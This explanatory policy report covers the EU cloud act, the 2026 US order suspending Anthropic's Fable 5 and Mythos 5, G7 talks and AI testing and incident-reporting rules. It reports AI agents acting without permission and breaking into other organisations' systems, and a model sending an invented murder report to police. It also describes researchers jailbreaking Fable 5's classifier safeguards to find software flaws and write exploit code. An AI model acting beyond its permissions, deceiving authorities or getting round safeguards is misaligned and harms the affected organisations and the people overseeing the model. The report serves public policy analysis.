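The US ambassador to the EU warned against decoupling the European and American technology markets. The European Parliament's research service reported in a November 2026 briefing that several European stakeholders supported the cloud act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worried about market access and considered the proposal discriminatory. Under the proposal, an American company could indeed lose a contract because of a US law, however well it had treated its European customers.

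The Commission replies that the EU remains open to partners and wants restrictions only where public order requires them. This is reasonable for the large part of the market that the higher levels do not affect. But it is little help to an American company bidding at level 3, which cannot qualify by improving its service because the obstacle is US law, which it cannot change.

These restrictions could lead to a trade dispute, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement opens many public contracts to foreign bidders. The Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order or safety. It has a strong case where a government has identified a specific danger, such as a foreign order that could shut down a police database. The points for European technology are harder to defend on this ground, because their stated purpose is to develop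 a European cloud and AI industry.

Some critics expect the act to make cloud services scarcer and therefore probably more expensive. The consultancy FleishmanHillard warned in *Beyond the headlines* (2026) that if the restrictions take effect before Europe has built enough capacity, cautious sectors that are already slow to adopt cloud services and AI could fall further behind. The Commission acknowledges that public authorities and companies will face direct compliance costs. It expects lower lifetime costs for IT systems and faster purchasing to offset the authorities' share, but its explanatory memorandum gives no figures for these savings. The exception for disproportionate cost would protect some buyers but leave them dependent on the same suppliers.

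The British technology association techUK estimates in *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* that the act would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. The estimate assumes that British companies lose access to public contracts at levels 3 and 4, so much of the loss would disappear if the Commission approved the United Kingdom for level 3. techUK represents companies that want this access.

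Others think the proposal is too weak. *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), by the European cloud providers' association CISPE, welcomed the definitions at levels 3 and 4 but criticised loopholes for subcontractors. The annex supports this complaint, because it covers only subcontractors that have a direct contract with the provider and, at levels 3 and 4, only those that may need access to classified or sensitive information. A foreign company further down the chain could escape the test. Eurosmart (2026), which represents digital security companies, wants the act to require level 3 or 4 in highly critical sectors.

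The Commission defends its narrower scope as proportionate. It also expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements over time, and the draft would let it later order private companies in critical sectors to assess their risks. Many of CISPE's members would benefit commercially from stricter rules, but the loophole CISPE points out is real.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

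Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. Its industry and internal market committees are responsible for the cloud act. Their rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's amendments, are Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green. They presented a joint draft report on 11 November.

According to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the rapporteurs fear "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". Under the Commission's draft, a provider might establish itself in the country with the most lenient authority and then use the label it gets there throughout the EU. The rapporteurs therefore want common standards and accredited auditors.

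They also propose a fixed list of activities for levels 3 and 4, according to techUK. Critical health information, social security and tax records would need level 3, while classified information, defence and intelligence would need level 4. A member state could deviate only if it notified the Commission and documented its reasons. The hospital in the example would then probably have to buy at level 3, so the American subsidiary could not bid, whichever EU country the hospital was in.

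Another amendment would make private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and transport, assess which of their activities need level 2, 3 or 4. A power company might need a protected cloud for controlling the grid but could keep its payroll with an American provider. The rapporteurs would also cut the time for moving to a compliant service from 12 months to six, which would barely be enough even for a small organisation. However, they would relax the rules on keeping technical usage data in Europe and, for some work, require only that staff be EU residents.

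techUK reports that the member states' draft text in the Council removes defence and national security from the act's scope. This fits the treaty, which leaves national security to each country, but it would exclude the activities with the strongest case for level 4.

Neither the rapporteurs' report nor the Council's draft is a final position, and Parliament and the Council have yet to negotiate a common text. Chips Act 2.0 is going through a separate procedure. FleishmanHillard expects the cloud act to take several years and wonders whether public buyers will start using the four levels in their tenders before then. Even if the act entered into force at the beginning of 2028, the Commission's timetable would give governments until early 2029 to assess their risks and some public bodies until early 2030 to change provider.

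## June 2026: the US order on Anthropic's models and the G7 summit at Evian

Nine days after the Commission presented its sovereignty package, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using its two newest models. The package could not have prevented this even if it had already been law, because its levels of protection cover cloud services but not the models that run on them.

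### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix software flaws.

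Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack these safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

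They did so within days. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated the model's safety controls. The US government acted instead on a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw.

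Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on Friday 12 June at 5.21 pm in Washington (11.21 pm in Brussels). *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the text. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before it could provide either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or an organisation founded elsewhere. The order therefore covered a bank in Paris, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

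The letter did not restrict American users, but they lost access to the models too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even a list of American customers would not have helped much, since a German employee may use an American firm's account. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. Its older models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

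### The security reason and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, who had until recently been the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had shown a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and he considered it serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

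Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account and does not mention such a request. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any such technique. When it later tested this, its Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability that they could get immediately from a Chinese supplier.

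The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal to lose, having filed for a stock market listing a few weeks before. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, part of the same Commerce Department that sent the letter, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But a cautious official could still have reasoned that only the safeguards separated a public product from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself thought too attractive to attackers for general release. One group had already found a gap, and nobody could be sure that the next one would be as small.

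Neither side denied that the Amazon researchers had got past the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it mattered, and the industry had no common scale for judging this. Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover the method. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure.

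Anthropic also objected on principle, arguing that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to be given that label, and the two were fighting over it in court, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which made the order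 look like part of a feud. That suspicion weakened two weeks later, when OpenAI agreed to a White House request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports. Anthropic, however, had received an order rather than a request, and it came three days after release.

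### Easing and lifting, 15 to 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the American organisations listed in an annex to the letter. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and, as Tech Policy Press noted, Anthropic's foreign employees. For a few days, a Dutch engineer at one of the listed companies could therefore use Mythos 5 while Dutch ministries could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

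The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which affects users in Europe as much as those in the United States.

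Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time:

- When a new model is a material advance in areas relevant to national security, the US government will get early access to it and to its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them before broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
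- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government compute for testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation, so it is hard to tell how many it made in exchange for ending the order. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but does not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that after the order was lifted, he wrote on X that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean technical safety or something more political. All the promises of early access and information are to Washington. Anthropic hopes that they may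 become a template for international coordination, but it offered the EU nothing comparable in this announcement.

### A licence requirement by private letter

Most export controls are published rules that list goods and destinations. The Commerce Department can also write privately to a company to inform it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By several accounts, it had never used one to control particular AI models before the June 2026 order.

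Export controls suit chips better than hosted models, because a chip is an object with a serial number that crosses a border on its way to a known buyer. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where such physical chokepoints exist. With a hosted model, only questions and answers travel, so it is harder to tell who is receiving the export but much easier to stop the service.

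Because nothing is physically shipped, it is also legally unclear whether a developer exports anything when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer. Sending the model's parameters abroad would be the clearest case of an export, but ordinary users never receive them. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export", and this could apply to foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the parameters.

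Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access alone probably does not count as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. According to the essay, the government's most likely reply is that access allows distillation, in which a user sends a model enough questions to train a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay responds by comparing the rule for ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that form.

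Rozenshtein finds the government's case more plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore be an export. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block them, so the legal argument depends in part on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted whether existing law covered it.

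The order's breadth is another weak point. One provision in Lutnick's letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to the whole world, allies included. He did not explain which military use he had in mind. The letter also relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits a new AI model better.

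A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later as a result of its talks with Anthropic. The legal doubts give foreign customers limited reassurance, since a developer that faces criminal penalties will obey first and let the courts decide whether the controls are lawful. If a court ruled against the department, Congress could give it the power it lacked by passing the bill on remote access.

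### The effects in Europe

Everyone in Europe who used Fable 5, whether at a company, a university or a public authority, lost access overnight and did not get it back for about 18 days. The damage was probably small in most cases, because the model had been available to them for only three days and they could go back to the previous one. The same interruption would be far more serious for a hospital or bank that had relied on a model for a year.

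European institutions lost more with Mythos 5, the model that mattered most to European cybersecurity. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later because of the order. Access to the public model returned within three weeks, but lifting the order did not immediately restore the EU's access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its international Glasswing partners, and on 1 July the Commission still hoped to "intensify" its talks with the company. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. That model was a useful substitute, but it was also American. ENISA obtained access to Mythos 5 only later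 in the year.

The ban covered Europeans on Anthropic's staff, including researchers, who were not permanent residents of the United States. Rozenshtein observes that it could have excluded some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss of access. That is a broad claim, and the clearest evidence for it is the EU's lost offer.

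Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the consultancy Gartner called the order the first case of a government blocking an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably not be the last. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 soon partly confirmed this, although customers had not yet started using that model. In the same article, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Chinese models to become an attractive backup for some purposes, especially models that users can run themselves. But he did not think any country, including China, was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington hesitate. Brookings compared the order with the American handling of the 2013 Snowden leaks about US surveillance, and predicted that allies branded as adversaries would respond in kind.

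The speed of the return is a reason for less alarm, since 18 days without a model harm a customer far less than a year would. But on 12 June nobody could know how long the interruption would last. The matter was settled quickly partly because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order took a popular product away from American voters and businesses too. A developer that learned to verify nationality could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and there would then be less pressure in the United States to end it.

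The evidence that Washington did not consult its allies is strong, though indirect. The letter was private, took effect the same evening, and became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the shutdown came without advance notice. The Commission had just spent weeks negotiating for a model that it then lost, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had known about the shutdown. An American official may have informally warned a colleague in London or Paris, but there is no sign that any ally had a say in the decision.

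### What the G7 leaders agreed at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. AI access dominated the discussions but hardly appears in the documents they signed. They did not agree on a joint declaration about it, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is the main text to mention frontier AI, and gives it part of one paragraph. The leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to the G7's existing groups. Banks share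 many systems, so it makes sense for finance ministers to discuss a model that finds flaws quickly. The paragraph contains no commitment on access, on testing models before release or on warning one another before a restriction.

Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". This call appears in a passage about energy and other commodities, and the United States supported it, so it is probably not a rebuke over the order to Anthropic five days earlier.

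The other relevant text is a G7 call to protect children and young people online. In it, the G7 asks chatbot makers to provide safe default settings, parental controls and ways to establish a user's age. It also supports shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, in order to measure the effect on minors' safety. Bitter quotes this passage without that purpose and presents it as a general agreement on evaluating AI, which would have been a considerable result. A common test for whether a chatbot harms teenagers would be valuable, but governments could not use it to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

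### The lunch with the company heads

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with more than a dozen heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The hosts also invited smaller firms from the other member countries, such as Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Japan's Sakana AI. Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that none of these countries wants to depend on the United States alone.

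Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give countries a place to cooperate. He told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his own, according to Japan Today. He was asking for governments to have a bigger role than the leaders' own texts give them. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere said afterwards that the guests had discussed several proposals and that "the consensus was we need something", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Gomez wanted democracies to hold not only first place in AI capability but also second, which China holds.

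Emmanuel Macron, the host, was the most openly critical. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He argued that nobody would buy US AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. He wanted governments' security agencies to cooperate first and expected progress on access within weeks. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

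Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory. She did not attack the order, and praised American steps to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models. She argued that the EU and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models. According to Reuters, she also compared AI with aviation, saying that both sides test planes before they fly and could lead the world in testing AI too. The comparison suits the Commission because it presents the EU's safety law as something the two sides have in common. It also gives some support to the American action, since aviation authorities ground planes when they find a fault. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, also favoured engaging with Washington so that all countries could benefit.

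Trump attended with Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). A week later The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, the American supply chain group that the EU was about to join. An official replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technology were compatible. Around the same time, Trump told Axios that the United States was ahead of everybody "by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way as a place for business. The administration was open to common standards if it led the work, but did not think it owed allies access to the best American models.

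### The trusted partners scheme

The most concrete idea at Évian came up at the opening dinner on 15 June, where several countries' representatives spoke to Lutnick about wider access to advanced models. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports, citing diplomatic sources, that under this idea selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would keep access to models that the United States withheld from others. They could use the models to build stronger defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. The reports do not explain who would choose the partners, what they would have to do in return or whether Washington could expel them without notice.

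Whether the partners were countries or companies would have made a great difference to the EU. If France qualified as a country, its ministries and power companies could all plan on access. If only companies qualified, each would have to apply separately, and a French power company might be a trusted partner while a Slovak one was not. This would also repeat the problem of the withdrawn 2025 chip rule.

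The access arrangements that followed were mostly for companies. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick called the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back "trusted partners", and OpenAI used the same term that day for the first users of GPT-5.6. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, the US government was to preview the most capable models before any trusted partner did, at a threshold that is classified, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. By September Washington had a programme that gave selected companies early access, but its rules were unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called it a whitelist. By early December, the talks at Évian seem to have produced no published scheme for allied countries.

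European organisations instead had to rely on Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that the company planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Commerce Department can still withdraw this access. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier said that EU legislation was not up for negotiation, presumably because the Commission expected Washington to ask for changes in return.

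Macron had also announced at Évian that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards. In September and October, France asked the other G7 members to set up a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. According to *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (UA.News, 2026), which relays a Politico report, the United States would not join the other six in a statement and wanted to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. France could publish only a summary in its own name and planned to try again in December.

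## July to December 2026: who may test the models, and who hears of accidents

Because France could not bring the United States into a G7 testing group, each government had to arrange its own access to new models. Testing a closed model requires the developer's permission, and in 2026 it increasingly required Washington's too. If testers get access weeks before release, the developer can still fix the problems they find. Testers can also learn what a criminal could do after a successful jailbreak if they get a version without safeguards.

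### CAISI and the American head start

CAISI has the best access of any of the bodies discussed here. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five.

The agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers often hand over models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some testing can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a joint task force. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers can use the findings to improve their products, and the government uses them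 to understand the risks and compare American AI with that of other countries. The announcement does not mention sharing results with allies.

All this is voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. It is also exposed to political pressure. Tom's Hardware writes that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was forced out as director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic.

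Trump's executive order of 2 June added a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the 30 days come before release to those partners, not before release to the public. If a developer planned to supply its partners on 1 October, US agencies could start testing on 1 September. A European agency could not start until 1 October, and then only if the developer and the US government had chosen it as a partner.

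Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under its separate export control powers. Developers therefore had reason to consider what might happen if they didn't volunteer their models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework in early August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. European companies and agencies that wanted to become trusted partners could not read the rules.

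### The British institute loses early access and regains it

UK AISI also relies on developers' goodwill. In late August 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested every earlier Anthropic model before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

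A likely explanation emerged later that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either the British test of GPT-6 Astra came after an American one or the White House had not applied the policy consistently.

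The official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. This is sensible if a model can find unknown flaws in an American power company's software, but a British or German power company may well use the same software, and a delay gives it less time to prepare. The United States also loses a capable tester. UK AISI had recently published findings about Mythos 5 agents acting without permission, which Anthropic and American officials could also use.

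By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, and American developers could again give UK AISI models before release, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which relays a report in *The Telegraph*. The British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI. The interruption had lasted about six weeks, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The White House could impose another just as easily, because UK AISI's access depends on a policy that no treaty or published rule protects.

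### ENISA and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic first offered an earlier version of Mythos to about 40 organisations, of which only UK AISI was outside the United States. By 1 June it had also offered ENISA access. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return was still a sensitive, unresolved question.

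The two sides argued for months about the type and scope of ENISA's access, and the June order complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, and nine days before the announcement Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports, citing a Commission spokesman, that ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra.

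ENISA's role differs from CAISI's. ENISA joined Project Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence. The agency can learn a good deal about the model this way, but it can't influence the release because it gets the model only after Anthropic has finished it. Anthropic does let Glasswing members share their findings with security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. If ENISA found a flaw in a program that hospitals use, it could warn the national authorities and the program's maker.

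### What the AI Office can test, and the Hungarian proposal

The AI Office's new legal powers include running its own evaluations of general-purpose models, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), so it does not need an invitation. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations at launch, so the office would probably have struggled to test it.

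A right to test also leaves open how to interpret the results. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model completes 30 out of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 40 and fails 30, OpenAI's method would give it a score of 70%, while a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 30%. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such judgements, so that it can compare and challenge their choices. This would make developers' reports easier to compare without requiring European officials to enter a laboratory.

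In an informal paper in October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who would be involved while developers were still building and testing their models. The team would assess risks and could slow or stop work on a model it considered dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Hungary's paper also calls for national contact points in case a developer loses control of a model, and for evaluators who have passed security checks in advance, as CaleaEuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports.

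Hungary's proposal is attractive because an inspector who sees a dangerous ability emerge during training can raise it months before the model reaches customers. ENISA saw Mythos 5 three months after the first partners did. Hungary can also cite industry support. In September, days after Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work within it. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that such voluntary promises are not enough and that governments must take over.

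The obstacle is that most of the laboratories are in the United States. The EU could make inspections a condition of selling a model in Europe, but a developer could sell there later or not at all, and its research in California would continue. A French inspector at OpenAI might also need an American licence under the deemed-export rule in US export law. Giving inspectors the power to halt development would probably require Washington's agreement, and the White House had just refused to join even a G7 statement on testing. An agreement on inspections without that power would be easier to negotiate, and Amodei's pledge could be a starting point.

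In a letter before the EU leaders' meeting of 13 November, Finland and Estonia called for two things the EU could organise by itself, a European plan for serious AI incidents and an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, partly to give Europe more influence. At a meeting of digital ministers in Brussels on 1 December, Tanács urged the EU to initiate an international agreement. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Anne Le Hénanff of France rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter for certain parts of the world and not for Europe. Others gave priority to Europe's own defences. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Germany's Karsten Wildberger said Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models.

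### The White House accord of 29 September

The Trump administration still opposed binding safety rules, but a series of incidents over the summer, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, had put it under pressure to act. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists its four measures:

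- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether some of the measures should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the accord as "grading each other's homework", though he thought this was better than companies grading only their own.

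The accord goes further than the G7's questionnaire in promising an outside check. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board, which need not show them to a government or the public. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring had failed, the board could have it fixed without disclosing the failure, and the developer would still have kept its promise. In the EU, the AI Office could ask the same company for the documents. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports that the signatories face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover under the AI Act.

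### Who must report an accident, and to whom

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Within a week it told AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, but it did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

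Late reporting was a particular concern. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent an invented murder report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell them. The task force warned that it would not tolerate such delays.

This sounded like a legal obligation, but a week later Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and California has such a law too.

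| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Internal teams and auditors report on a company's controls | A committee of the company's own board | None |
| US task force's call | AI companies report security incidents | The US government | None named |
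| California law | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents | State authorities | Up to $1 million per violation |

The European rule is clearer, but the American one may prove broader. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it does, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that caused no such harm might not count. The American task force plans procedures for laboratories to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Near misses are useful to know about because the same method may do a lot of harm later.

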